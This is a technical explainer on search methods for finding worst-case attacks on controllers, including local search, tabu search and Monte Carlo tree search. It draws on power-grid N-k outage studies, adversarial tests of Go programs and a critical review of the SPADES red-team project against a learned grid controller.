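Dropping an action can raise the reference gap when the gap is near zero because no controller can counter the attack. It can also help when the attack has a limited budget, since removing one action that uses a lot of the budget can make room for two that use less.

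### The cost of a round

With five actions in the set and 35 outside it, there are 5 × 35 = 175 possible swaps. If the tester averages each fitness value over 20 scenarios, one round takes 3,500 rollouts, or just under an hour at one second each. Ten rounds take about ten hours, compared with five months for running every set of five in the same 20 scenarios. A tester with many processors can evaluate all the neighbours in a round at the same time, because the evaluations don't depend on each other.

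Greedy choice is even simpler. It starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the action that raises the fitness most until the budget is full, without removing any. Choosing five actions out of 40 takes 40 + 39 + 38 + 37 + 36 = 190 evaluations. A common approach is to build the first set greedily and then improve it with swaps.

Searching timed schedules takes longer. If each of the five actions can start at any of 20 moments, there are 95 ways to move one action to another time and 3,500 ways to replace it with a different action at any time. One round then takes 3,595 evaluations, or about 20 hours with 20 scenarios. That is slow but feasible, unlike trying all 2.1 trillion schedules.

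### An example with five actions

Suppose the menu has only five actions, a to e, and the budget allows two. On their own, a scores 3, b and c score 2 each, and d and e score 1 each. The invented scores for the ten pairs are:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| **b** | | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **c** | | | 3 | 2.5 |
| **d** | | | | **9** |

Greedy selection picks *a* first because it has the highest single score. The best second action is *b* or *c*, and either gives a score of 4. Swapping can then improve the set *ab* by replacing *a* with *c*, which gives *bc* and a score of 7. Every neighbour of *bc* contains exactly one of *b* and *c* and scores at most 4, so the search stops.

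The best pair is de, with a score of 9. It shares no action with bc, so reaching it from bc takes two swaps, and the first always lowers the score. A search that starts from ad, ae, bd, be, cd or ce moves directly to de, because de is a neighbour of all six and scores higher than their other neighbours. Counting de itself, seven of the ten possible starting pairs lead to the best answer, but the greedy start is one of the other three.

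The seven depend on step 4 taking the best neighbour. A common shortcut accepts the first improvement it finds, which saves evaluations. Starting from bd, that version might try bc before de, accept bc and get stuck at 7.

### When greedy choice and swaps come with a guarantee

In this example, d and e do little damage alone and a great deal together. Local search has much better guarantees when the opposite holds and each action adds less as the set grows. Mathematicians call such a fitness function submodular. For any sets S ⊆ T and any action x outside T,

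F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {x}) − F(T).

Two further conditions are that the empty set scores zero and that adding an action never lowers the score. When all three conditions hold, greedy choice reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score, and any set that no swap can improve reaches at least half of that score.

The argument for greedy choice is short. Let O be the best set of k actions. Adding all of O to the current set S would bring the score to at least F(O), so these k actions together would close the whole shortfall, F(O) − F(S). Because each action adds most when it comes first, at least one of them would close 1/k of the shortfall by itself. Greedy choice picks an action at least that good, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall. After k steps,

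F(S) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × F(O).

For k = 5, the bracket is 0.67. As k grows it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

Suppose no swap improves a full set S. We can pair each action in O but not in S with one in S but not in O, and each incoming action adds no more than its partner contributes to S. The incoming actions together would add at least F(O) − F(S), and the contributions of the outgoing ones sum to at most F(S). So F(O) − F(S) ≤ F(S), which means F(S) is at least half of F(O).

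The five-action example violates the first condition, because action e adds 1 to the score of the empty set but 8 to the score of a set that already contains d. If the conditions held, greedy choice with k = 2 would be guaranteed at least 75 per cent of the best score, but here it reaches only 44 per cent. The swap search reaches 78 per cent by luck. If de scored 90, the search would still go from ab to bc and stop there, at 8 per cent of the best score.

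A power grid can satisfy or violate the condition of diminishing returns. Once three outages have caused a blackout, a fourth adds no damage, which satisfies it. But when two devices back each other up, losing the second does more damage than losing the first, which violates it. The reference gap also violates the condition that adding an action never lowers the objective, because an added action can lower the gap.

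### Line outages that do harm only together

Grid planners have studied how to choose the worst k outages for decades, and their results show how often outages matter in combination. *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure* (Eppstein and Hines, 2012) uses a model of the Polish transmission grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Eppstein and Hines first adjusted the model so that no single outage could cause a large failure, which they defined as at least 10 per cent of the grid's nodes losing contact with its largest connected part. Their search then found 148,243 different sets of two to five outages that did cause one. Each set is minimal, meaning that the large failure does not happen if any one of its outages is left out.

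All these sets violate submodularity if the fitness is 1 for a large failure and 0 otherwise, because the last outage in a set raises the score from 0 to 1 but adds nothing on its own. Greedy selection has no basis for choosing a first action on this grid, since all 2,896 actions score zero individually. The usual screening methods, including one based on how much power each line carries before the outage, would also miss many of the sets.

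Eppstein and Hines avoid the problem by starting with too many outages. The method has three stages:

- Disconnect 80 lines or transformers at random. If the grid survives, try another 80, and after 20 failed attempts double the number.
- Test random halves of the failing set until one of them also fails, and repeat with the smaller set. Below about 20 outages, keep two thirds each time instead of half. Give up and start afresh if 20 subsets in a row survive.
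- At five outages, remove them one at a time until every remaining one is necessary.

The number of simulations per set grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, whereas there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five outages from 2,896 components. A tester could apply the same method to a controller by disabling 20 of the 40 devices and then shrinking the attack. The tester would have to use the loss to guide the shrinking, because the reference gap is close to zero for attacks that large. At the end, the tester would run the reference controller on the small sets to see which ones it could have handled.

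Kim, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Power Systems*, used a model of the same Polish grid but looked for the single worst set. Their attacks triple a line's impedance (its opposition to the flow of current) instead of cutting the line. They measure an attack by the smallest adjustment to generation and demand, in megawatts, that brings the grid back within its voltage limits. Their program treats each line's impedance as a continuous variable and uses gradients to find a few lines to attack, then tries combinations of those lines. They compared it with two simpler methods based on each line's effect alone.

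| How the lines were chosen | Three lines (MW) | Five lines (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| The lines that do most harm alone | 303 | 594 |
| The best combination of the 16 lines that do any harm alone | 578 | 598 |
| The best combination of lines from the gradient search | 578 | 1,460 |

In the three-line case, the first row differs from the other two by one line. Replacing one of the three lines that do the most harm alone with another harmful line raises the adjustment from 303 to 578 megawatts. For five lines, the best combination of individually harmful lines reaches only 598 megawatts, so the set that reaches 1,460 must include at least one line whose weakening does no measurable harm alone. A tester who shortened the menu by testing one action at a time would have removed that line.

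A swap also improved the gradient search's result. The five lines that the search weighted most heavily scored 1,087 megawatts. Swapping one of them, which it had turned up to the maximum, for a line it had turned up by less than a quarter of the maximum raised the score to 1,460 megawatts. The actions that one method ranks highest are thus a reasonable starting set for swaps but a poor final answer.

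Neither study includes a learned controller. Eppstein and Hines simulate automatic responses with fixed rules, and Kim and colleagues assume an operator who finds a nearly ideal response. The megawatts in the table remain after that response, so they reflect weaknesses of the grid that a better controller could do little about.

Kim and colleagues also point out that any search that relies on a simulator can miss the most damaging attacks. Some attacks are so severe that the power-flow equations have no solution, and a search that accepts only solvable cases discards them. In one of their five-line tests, a standard formulation did this and returned a milder attack, while theirs gave unsolvable cases an infinite score and found the severe one. In a controller test, a crashed rollout could also be a software fault, so the tester should put those action sets aside and inspect them before giving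 them a maximum loss.

Ranking single outages first can still help. In *High Order Contingency Selection using Particle Swarm Optimization and Tabu Search*, Chegu (2010) searched for severe sets of two and three outages on small test grids. In particle swarm optimisation, a group of candidate sets moves through the search space, each drawn towards the best sets found so far. When Chegu numbered the lines by the severity of their single outages, many severe combinations were close together in that space, and the search became much faster. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, since Chegu used the ranking to order the lines and did not delete any. However, a swarm that concentrates on one part of the space will still tend to miss sets like de, whose members rank last.

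Some methods can prove that no attack was missed. *The N-K Problem in Power Grids* (2009) uses a cutting-plane method, which adds mathematical constraints step by step until they rule out every attack below a certain size. The proof needs equations for the grid and for the response to the attack, and a black-box simulator containing a neural network does not provide them. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) argues that fast rankings of outages cannot ensure the worst ones stay on the list, and proposes a screening method with an adjustable guarantee on how many of the severe outages it keeps.

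### Getting away from a local optimum

The simplest remedy for a search stuck at bc is to restart it from another pair. A random starting pair leads to de with probability 0.7, so at least one of three independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. On a larger menu, the chance of success per start is unknown and may be small. If it is 1 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 300 starts. Besides random sets, the starting sets should include the greedy set, the most heavily loaded lines and a few attacks from earlier tests, all of which add little computation.

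Repeated results give some idea of when to stop. Eppstein and Hines estimate the total number of dangerous sets from how often their search returns one it already has. If it has found i different sets, and the next new one takes Δ more finds on average, the estimated total is

i × Δ / (Δ − 1).

If the search has found 900 different sets and one in every ten finds is new, the estimated total is 1,000, so about 100 remain to be found. The formula assumes that all sets are equally easy to find, but restarted local search reaches some optima from far more starting sets than others. The estimate will then usually be too low, because the missing optima are the ones that few starts lead to.

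Tabu search continues from the local optimum. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) sets out its principles as a general strategy for combinatorial problems like this one. The search always moves to the best permitted neighbour, even if it is worse than the current set, and a list of recent moves stops it from going straight back. Suppose an action that has just left the set may not return for two moves. From bc, the best neighbour is ab (tied with ac), with a score of 4. Without the list, the search would then return to bc. With c forbidden, it moves to ad at 3.5, and from there to de at 9. Programs usually lift the ban when a forbidden move would beat the best score so far.

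*Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) cites a 2001 conference paper that used tabu search to choose sets of k grid outages. Chegu combined tabu search with the particle swarm because the swarm tends to settle on one best set. Adding tabu search makes it return several severe sets, which is more useful to an operator preparing for more than one.

Simulated annealing uses chance instead of a list. It picks a random neighbour, always accepts an improvement, and accepts a loss of Δ in fitness with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the search. Moving from bc to ab lowers fitness by 3. The search accepts that move 37 per cent of the time at T = 3, and about once in 400 attempts at T = 0.5. A suitable starting temperature depends on the units of fitness, so a tester who switches from megawatts to a fraction of demand has to set it again. Annealing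 evaluates one neighbour per step instead of 175, which helps when rollouts are slow, but it needs many steps.

### Repeated sets and noisy scores

A search that moves back and forth over the same region will reach many action sets more than once. Storing their scores in a cache avoids running them again. Suppose each set contains five of 40 possible actions. After one swap, the new set has 175 swap neighbours, but 39 of them already have scores, namely the previous set and 38 of its neighbours. The cache therefore saves 22 per cent of the runs in the second round, and it saves more when restarts lead to the same optimum. It must also record the scenarios behind each score, because otherwise the search may compare a score from mild weather with one from a storm.

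Random variation in the rollouts is a more serious problem, because each round picks the swap with the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose all 175 swaps are exactly as good as the current set, losses vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 between scenarios, and the tester averages each swap's loss over 20 scenarios. Each average then has a standard error of 0.22. If the errors are independent, the best-looking swap will appear about 0.6 better than the current set. Noise can also lead the search to choose a swap that weakens the attack, and the next round then starts from the weaker set.

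Running every neighbour with the same random seeds reduces the error in the comparison. The tester can also demand a minimum improvement before accepting a swap, and rerun the leading few swaps in fresh scenarios before choosing among them. To save rollouts, the tester can run all 175 swaps in five scenarios each, then run only the best 35 in 15 more. This takes 1,400 rollouts, compared with 3,500 for running every swap in 20 scenarios, but it may eliminate the best swap if its first five scenarios are unlucky. The final set's score still needs a separate check, because choosing the highest scores favours sets that scored well by luck.

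### Discarding candidates in the game of Go

A search can also save work by quickly proving that a candidate cannot succeed. A study of Go programs did this on a large scale. The program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs an estimate of who is winning (the value) and a recommendation for the next move (the policy). The program then improves on these outputs by looking ahead through possible continuations.

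*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests four open-source programs of this type. It takes positions from recorded games and adds one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory that one player already controls. The menu is all such stones, and the budget is two. Added stones count as harmless if an examiner program finds that they change the chance of winning by no more than 0.1. The examiner is KataGo, the strongest of the four, using 800 simulated continuations, so it is also the reference controller. An attack on the value succeeds if the tested program then misjudges the chance of winning by a wide margin, and an attack on the policy succeeds if the program picks a move that loses much of that chance.

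An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and running the examiner on each would have been far too slow. Lan and colleagues found a test that does without it. Write s for the original position, s′ for the altered one, v for the tested program's estimate and V for the examiner's. A successful attack on the value needs |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, and a harmless alteration needs |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Together these imply

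|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4.

The examiner computes V(s) once per position, so checking each candidate requires only a quick estimate from the tested program. This check removed more than 99 per cent of candidates and cannot remove a successful attack.

The other shortcut works backwards from the end of the game. If a stone on a given point would still matter late in the game, when most territory is settled, it very probably mattered earlier too. So once the search rejects a stone because it matters in a late position, it can largely ignore that stone in earlier positions. Lan and colleagues prove this under assumptions that hold in most positions but not all, so the shortcut may miss a few attacks. Against networks without look-ahead, the complete search was usually more than a hundred times faster than trying everything.

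With two stones and a threshold of 0.5, the policy attack succeeded in 92 to 97 per cent of games against the four networks without look-ahead. When KataGo looked ahead through 50 continuations, the value attack succeeded in 58 per cent of 19 games and the policy attack in 68 per cent. One added stone was enough for the policy attack in only 21 per cent of these games. Look-ahead also meant that the search needed more computation. The tested program evaluated roughly 90,000 positions per game and the examiner had to run on about 42,000 of them, so the shortcuts saved only about half of the examiner's work.

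The examiner can also be wrong, so Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. They recognised the program's new move as a mistake in every case when the program played without look-ahead, but in only 70 per cent of cases when it used look-ahead. Some of the remaining 30 per cent may be real errors too subtle for an amateur to see, but they are weaker evidence because only another program of the same kind has classed them as errors.

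The results also suggest that the attacks worked partly because the networks gave too much weight to the most recent move, which was always an added stone. Averaging the network's recommendations over two orders of the same moves reduced the success rate of the two-stone policy attack from 100 to 89 per cent, and that of the one-stone attack from 84 to 58 per cent. The search also found attacks in 10 of 20 games of NoGo, a simpler board game.

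Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into the positions they had found. Another group soon trained an adversary that plays whole games against KataGo, but Lan and colleagues objected that its 2022 version won only under a scoring rule that counts dead stones in an unusual way.

The inequality also applies to other controllers wherever a measurement that takes little compute limits the score. The backward shortcut is harder to transfer because it relies on territory in Go becoming settled as the game goes on, and a power grid has no obvious equivalent.

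### Searches against groups of learned agents

The closest published match to a subset search against learned controllers is *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues ask which k agents in a trained team an adversary should take over to do the most harm, when the other agents keep their trained policies unchanged. They prove that this choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

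Scoring even one set takes a lot of computation here, because the captured agents must first learn to do damage. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict how much reward the team would lose if a given group turned against it. These predictions correlated closely with the results of training the adversaries (0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a taxi-dispatching task). Their greedy method repeatedly adds the agent that increases the predicted loss most. Their other method uses reinforcement learning to choose the k agents in sequence, so it can pick an agent that becomes useful only after later picks.

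In a battle with 144 agents, the team's reward was 731 when the adversary chose 18 agents to control at random, 611 when it chose them greedily and 505 when it used the learned choice. When the adversary controlled 36 agents, the reward was about 86 with either greedy or learned choice and 250 with random choice. The learned choice beat the greedy one in ten of 18 tasks, and Li and colleagues report that it did best when the adversary controlled many agents. One would expect this if the value of controlling an agent depends on which others the adversary controls.

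At least one of the two methods beat all five alternatives in 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception was a taxi task with 100 agents and 16 captured, where picking the agents with the most neighbours in view reduced the reward to 141, compared with 154 for greedy choice, 172 for random choice and 187 for the learned choice. These figures are averages of five runs, which varied little for the neighbour count and greedy choice but widely for random choice and the learned choice, so the order of the last two may be due to chance. Counting neighbours worked badly in the battles because it picked agents in the middle of the crowd, away from the fighting at the front.

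These attacks replace the decision-makers, whereas an adversary on the voltage grid disables equipment around a controller that still works. Li and colleagues never revise a pick, so their results do not show whether swaps would find more damaging groups. Swap search is a general method, and no known study has run it over an adversary's menu against a single learned controller.

Local search would be easy to test first on a grid small enough to check every set, such as the 20-line grid where Peter and Korkali ran every set of five lines. One round of swaps there takes 75 evaluations, so a tester could run the search from many starting sets and count how often it reaches the worst set. Kim and colleagues made the same kind of check on a smaller grid, where the three-line attack their program found was the worst of all the combinations they enumerated.

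## What did tree search find against a power-grid controller?

Some attacks have steps that must happen in order. To change a battery's settings, an adversary must first reach the battery's computer network and then gain control of the device. These early steps do no damage to the grid, so greedy selection scores them at zero. Replacing one of them in a finished attack makes every later step that depends on it impossible. Monte Carlo tree search suits such attacks better because it scores an early step by the complete attacks that follow from it. In the SPADES project, a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) built a tree search to test a learned grid controller.

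### How tree search works

The search builds a tree of partial attacks. At the root, the adversary has done nothing yet. Each branch is one adversary action, so a path down from the root is a sequence of actions. One iteration has four stages:

1. Select. Start at the root and keep following the branch with the highest score, until you reach a point where some action is still untried.
2. Expand. Add one untried action to the tree as a new branch.
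3. Simulate. Complete the attack with random actions until the budget runs out, then run the simulator on the whole sequence and record its fitness.
4. Back up. Update the average fitness and the visit count of every branch on the path.

After a set number of iterations, the search selects the best first action, makes the resulting node the new root and starts again for the second action. Each iteration needs only one rollout because only complete attacks receive a fitness score.

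The score in the first stage is usually the upper-confidence rule:

score(a) = F̄(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a)).

F̄(a) is the average fitness of the attacks through branch a, n(a) is the number of those attacks, N is the number of attacks that reached the point where the branch starts, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches with high average fitness, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The rule dates from *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). Test planners still use tree search, as in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026).

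Suppose the search has run 30 attacks through three possible first actions, with these invented results:

| First action | Attacks tried | Average fitness | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.50 | 0.91 | **0.54** |
| B | 8 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | **1.60** | 0.43 |

With c = 1 the next attack starts with C, which the search has barely tried, and with c = 0.1 it starts with A. The right value of c depends on how widely fitness varies. If the worst attack on a grid scores only 0.06 more than a harmless one, c = 1 spreads the search almost evenly over all branches.

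Tree search would also solve the earlier five-action example, in which greedy selection started with *a* and missed the best pair, *de*. The average fitness over all possible second actions is 3.6 after *a*, 4.1 after *b* or *c*, 4.3 after *e* and 4.6 after *d*. The search therefore spends most of its iterations on *d* and finds *de*. With 40 actions, *d*'s advantage nearly disappears, because a random second action is *e* only once in 39 tries. At that rate, finding 9 instead of 3 adds only about 0.15 to *d*'s average, so a branch with one excellent continuation can look ordinary for a long time. Backing up the best fitness instead of the average would help if the simulator has little random noise.

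Tree search is less suited to attacks in which the order of actions doesn't matter. A basic tree treats the 120 orderings of the same five actions as 120 different attacks and splits its rollouts among them.

Engineers had already used tree search to look for failures in aircraft systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), from NASA, modified tree search to find the most likely path to a failure when the tester cannot see the simulator's internal state. The modified search needs access only to the simulator's random number generator. An extension looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which is close to searching on the reference gap.

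### The SPADES controller

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led the Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES) project for the US Department of Energy from January 2020 to July 2023, and Siemens supplied the red team. Arnold (2020), in *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)*, put the award at about $3.2 million. *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage Tasks 3 and 4 Report* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2023), the project's last report, includes the red team's own reports as an appendix.

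Like the controller that Roberts and colleagues trained, the one in SPADES steadies the grid using devices that the adversary has not compromised, but these include batteries as well as solar inverters. The controller has to reduce both voltage oscillation and imbalance between the grid's three alternating voltages, called phases. A large imbalance can overheat motors.

A December 2021 project talk on *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* gives the design. Each inverter runs its own copy of the policy. The policy reads the local phase voltages, estimates of oscillation and imbalance, the inverter's spare capacity and its own previous action. It then shifts the curve that determines how the inverter responds to voltage, by a separate amount for each phase. The training reward penalises five things:

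- the largest oscillation on the grid
- the largest imbalance
- frequent changes of settings
- settings far from their defaults
- solar power that the inverters hold back

During training, a single policy reads the average of all the devices' measurements and sends the same action to every inverter. After training, each copy of the policy acts only on local measurements. The training method makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, runs the simulator with each change and moves the parameters towards the changes that earned more reward. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* reports that this method learned an order of magnitude faster than a standard reinforcement-learning method.

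In late 2022 the team combined real equipment with a simulated grid of 37 buses (connection points) that represented Ocracoke Island in North Carolina. In one experiment, an attack switched off all the batteries on one phase while batteries were helping to meet a peak in demand. The controller reduced the resulting imbalance by about one percentage point, and the remaining batteries supplied as much power as before. The laboratory found that the controller was effective against attacks on up to about 40 per cent of inverter capacity when they were spread fairly evenly over the grid. Beyond that, the remaining devices lack the capacity to cancel the attack completely.

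### Costed moves and a budget

The red team divided adversary actions into three levels. Exposure actions gain access to a device, exploitability actions gain the power to change its behaviour, and end effects make the change, such as disconnecting an inverter or fixing a voltage regulator in one position. Only end effects alter the grid simulation. The simulator tracks whether each device is invisible, visible, accessible or compromised, and each action can make further actions available. Every action uses some of the adversary's limited resources, and an attack ends when too little remains for another.

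Leao, Vempati and colleagues (2023) describe the method in full in *AI-based Identification of Most Critical Cyberattacks in Industrial Systems*. The paper first circulated as *Augmented Digital Twin for Identification of Most Critical Cyberattacks in Industrial Systems*. For the experiments, specialists in security testing and power systems set the costs with the Delphi technique, in which experts give scores anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In one example on a scale from 0 to 20, the first estimates ranged from 12 to 15, and the group settled on 14 after three rounds.

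The red team's addendum of June 2023 presents a different system. The cost of exposure is the sum of four scores from 1 to 10, so it lies between 4 and 40. The cost of exploitability is

100 × e^(4 − ES),

where ES is a published rating, from 0.1 to 4, of how easy a weakness is to exploit. That gives costs from 100 to about 4,900. The cheapest exploit would then cost two and a half times as much as the most expensive access step. Yet in the nine attacks that Leao and colleagues report, the adversary spent 52 per cent of its budget on access, 10 per cent on exploits and 38 per cent on end effects. Those shares fit the experts' scores much better than the formulas. The choice of cost system matters because it decides which attacks the search can afford.

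Leao and colleagues also propose, but did not need, a way to derive costs from pairwise comparisons. It borrows the Elo system that chess organisations use to rate players. If φ_A and φ_B are the current costs of two actions, the expected result of comparing them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((φ_B − φ_A)/K)),

and the cost of A rises if experts judge it more demanding than expected. Only the difference between the two costs enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to every cost would leave all comparisons unchanged. But it would change what a budget buys. If a minor action costs 100 and a major one 300, three minor actions cost the same as one major action. At 1,100 and 1,300, they cost two and a half times as much. Elo ratings therefore need a fixed zero point before anyone can add them up and compare the total with a budget.

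### Which way the indicator runs

The search needs a fitness, and the red team built it from two performance indicators. Voltage imbalance (VI) is the largest deviation of any phase from the average of the three phases at the same bus, as a fraction of that average. The substation power factor (SPF) is the share of the power passing through the substation that does useful work. The combined indicator is

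(1 − VI + SPF) / 2.

Suppose VI is 0.02 and SPF is 0.98 on an ordinary day, which gives an indicator of 0.98. If an attack raises VI to 0.06 and lowers SPF to 0.90, the indicator falls to 0.92. More imbalance lowers the indicator, so an adversary should want a low indicator.

The red team's November 2022 report contradicts itself about whether a higher indicator value means a more damaging attack. It first says that it does, which would let the search use the indicator directly as its goal, but then treats attacks that bring the indicators closer to 0 as better. The main text of the final report also describes the search as maximising its indicators. Leao and colleagues instead describe an adversary who minimises, which fits the formula. One extra rollout without any attack would settle the matter, because it should get one of the lowest fitness values.

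In the invented example, imbalance triples, but because of the weighting, two thirds of the indicator's fall comes from the power factor. The controller's training reward includes imbalance but not the power factor, so a search on the combined indicator may return attacks that mostly harm something the controller was not trained to protect.

### The test on three buses

The red team first tried the search on a three-bus grid with an inverter at each bus, and based fitness on voltage imbalance alone. The search returned a sequence of 16 actions that affected two of the three inverters. Five of the actions gained access, six were exploits and five changed the grid.

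The 16 decisions took about 7.3 hours of computing time in total. The first took 1.7 hours and the last took less than a minute, because a smaller remaining budget leaves fewer actions to choose from. The sequence did not include the control centre, which the red team had assigned higher costs than other devices.

This test shows that the parts of the program worked together and that the search responded to costs. The red team reported the sequence and the computing times but not the final imbalance, and no other method was used to attack the same grid. The result therefore does not show how close the sequence came to the worst attack within the budget, although a three-bus grid would have been a good size to test this.

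### The test on the larger grid

The second test used a much larger grid, made of two copies of a standard 123-bus network joined at one substation, with solar panels on nearly every bus. Leao and colleagues linked the grid to a computer network with 244 devices, including 91 solar inverters and 91 controllers that manage electrical loads. Each simulation covered 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in one-second steps.

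A 32-core computer ran for 504 hours to generate 504,217 random attacks for comparison with the search results. These attacks obeyed the same costs, budget and access rules as the search. Each search result's score is the percentage of these random attacks that did less damage. All nine search runs had the same budget and differed only in the number of iterations.

| Iterations | Hours per run | Percentiles of the three runs |
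|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21 to 27 | 98.4, 96.2, above 99.9 |
| 5,000 | 60 to 69 | 95.1, 98.4, 93.1 |
| 7,500 | 64 to 103 | 98.1, 96.2, 98.4 |

Seven of the nine results lie between the 95.1st and 98.4th percentiles. The best result came from the shortest run, which is test 3 in Leao and colleagues' table (their text once calls it test 4). Running more iterations didn't help, and the authors suggest that a visible improvement may require ten times as many.

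These percentiles are high, but a few random guesses would often do as well. The chance that the best of m random attacks beats the p-th percentile is

1 − (p/100)^m.

With 20 random attacks, the chance that at least one beats the 95th percentile is 64 per cent. The median result of the nine runs was the 98.1st percentile, which 36 random attacks have an even chance of reaching. A tester needs 186 random attacks for a 95 per cent chance of beating the 98.4th percentile.

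Leao and colleagues did not compare tree search with random search given equal computing time, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the result. The random sample used 504 × 32 = 16,128 core-hours, or about 115 seconds on one core per attack. The tree search ran on a single processor, and its shortest run took 21 hours. In that time, one core could have generated about 650 random attacks. The best of 650 would beat the 98.4th percentile with a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the 99.9th percentile about half the time. The figure of 650 is approximate because the two tests used different processors, but even the best of 130 random attacks would beat the 98.4th percentile with a probability of 88 per cent. On this estimate, random search would very probably have found stronger attacks than eight of the nine tree search runs did.

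A percentile also doesn't measure the size of the damage. More than 8,000 of the random attacks did more harm than a result at the 98.4th percentile, and the worst of them might have done slightly more or several times more. The random attacks may also be a weak baseline. If most of them use their budget on access and seldom reach a device that affects the grid, almost any attack that reaches one gets a high percentile.

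### Why the search may have done so badly

One likely reason is the large number of possible first moves. If most of the 244 devices are possible entry points, 2,000 iterations allow about eight attacks per device, before counting the links between devices. The upper-confidence rule normally tries every branch once before it repeats any, so the first decision would rest on only a few random completions per entry point. The search can't reverse a bad first decision, because it commits to that move and plans all later moves from it.

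The search may also have simulated better attacks than it returned. Each run involved at least 2,000 iterations, and each iteration produces a complete attack and its fitness. But the program returns the sequence built from its step-by-step choices, which need not be the strongest attack simulated. Recording and returning the best attack found would take almost no extra computing and guarantee a result at least as good as the best random completion.

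*Progressive widening* limits the number of branches by starting with few actions at each point and adding more only as visits to that point increase. If the limit were the square root of the visit count, a search with 2,000 iterations would consider about 45 entry points and try each one about 44 times on average. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied tree search with progressive widening to software that predicts an aircraft's path. There too, the fitness is known only at the end of a run. The study compared tree search with plain random simulation and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws a batch of samples and shifts its sampling towards the best of them. Tree search found more failures, and they were more severe and more likely.

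Random sampling therefore does not always match tree search. The result depends on the problem and the version of the search, so the SPADES runs needed their own comparison. Other methods may also do better than tree search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. Researchers have nonetheless continued to use tree search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines it with critical states that experts identify, and cites earlier successes with tree search.

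The SPADES findings about which devices matter are more convincing. The best tree-search attack and the most damaging random attack both went through the same router, although the network contained many similar ones. Five of the nine runs also entered through the same load controller, out of 91. Leao and colleagues argue that inspecting the computer network alone would not have singled out these devices, because their importance comes from their effect on the grid. A utility could act on this finding even if none of the nine attacks is the worst possible.

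### What happened to the trained controller

The laboratory's main finding from the red-team work is that the controller performed worse outside its training conditions. In the final report, the red-team section describes these conditions as attack scenarios outside the training set, such as different grid layouts and sets of devices, while the conclusion refers to grids other than the one that produced the training data. The drop in performance is credible because the laboratory was reporting a weakness in its own controller, but the size of the drop is unknown.

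The only evidence in the main text is a figure showing one example run. In it, the adversary kept changing its devices' settings, and imbalance kept increasing despite the controller. The figure includes no matching run with the controller off or with a reference controller, so readers cannot tell whether the controller made things worse, helped a little or faced an attack that nothing could have stopped. The laboratory also does not report how many attacks the red team tried or how many succeeded.

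The appended reports do not fill this gap, because neither test of the search includes the trained controller. They document how Siemens built the attack menu, the cost model and the search. In November 2022 the red team said its ultimate goal was to test the project's learned defences and its next step was an attack search on the larger grid. The addendum of June 2023 reports that search. Leao and colleagues ran the same experiments with the grid's ordinary controls. The nine percentiles rank attacks by L_off, the loss with the learned controller off, so an attack that ranks high may be one that the controller handles well.

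Two other statements in the final report conflict with its appendix. The main text lists interrupted power delivery, voltage oscillation and voltage imbalance as indicators that the search tried to worsen. According to the November 2022 report, the red team had left out oscillation because it would require a different kind of simulation, and had not explicitly considered interrupted delivery because the model lacked the necessary protective equipment. The documented searches therefore never tested whether the controller could stop oscillations, which is half of its task.

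The documents also conflict on whether the red team was independent. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's project page, *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)*, promised an independent red team, and the appendix opens by stating that the red team did not interact with the rest of the project. But the red team's reports describe repeated discussions with the laboratory about attacks, indicators and software, and the project's leader is a co-author of the Leao paper. Such cooperation is normal and probably improved the simulations, but it means that the people who designed the controller also helped decide which attacks the simulator could represent.

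One possible explanation for the loss of performance is that the policy learned from measurements averaged over all devices but acts on local ones. Local readings should resemble the average when an attack takes the same share of capacity at every bus, as in the tests from the 2021 talk. A concentrated attack or a different grid can produce local readings far from any in its training data. The changing attack in the example figure is another possible cause, since a policy that has adapted to one set of harmful settings may respond too late to the next. Tests that change only the grid, only the location of the attack or only its timing could distinguish these explanations.

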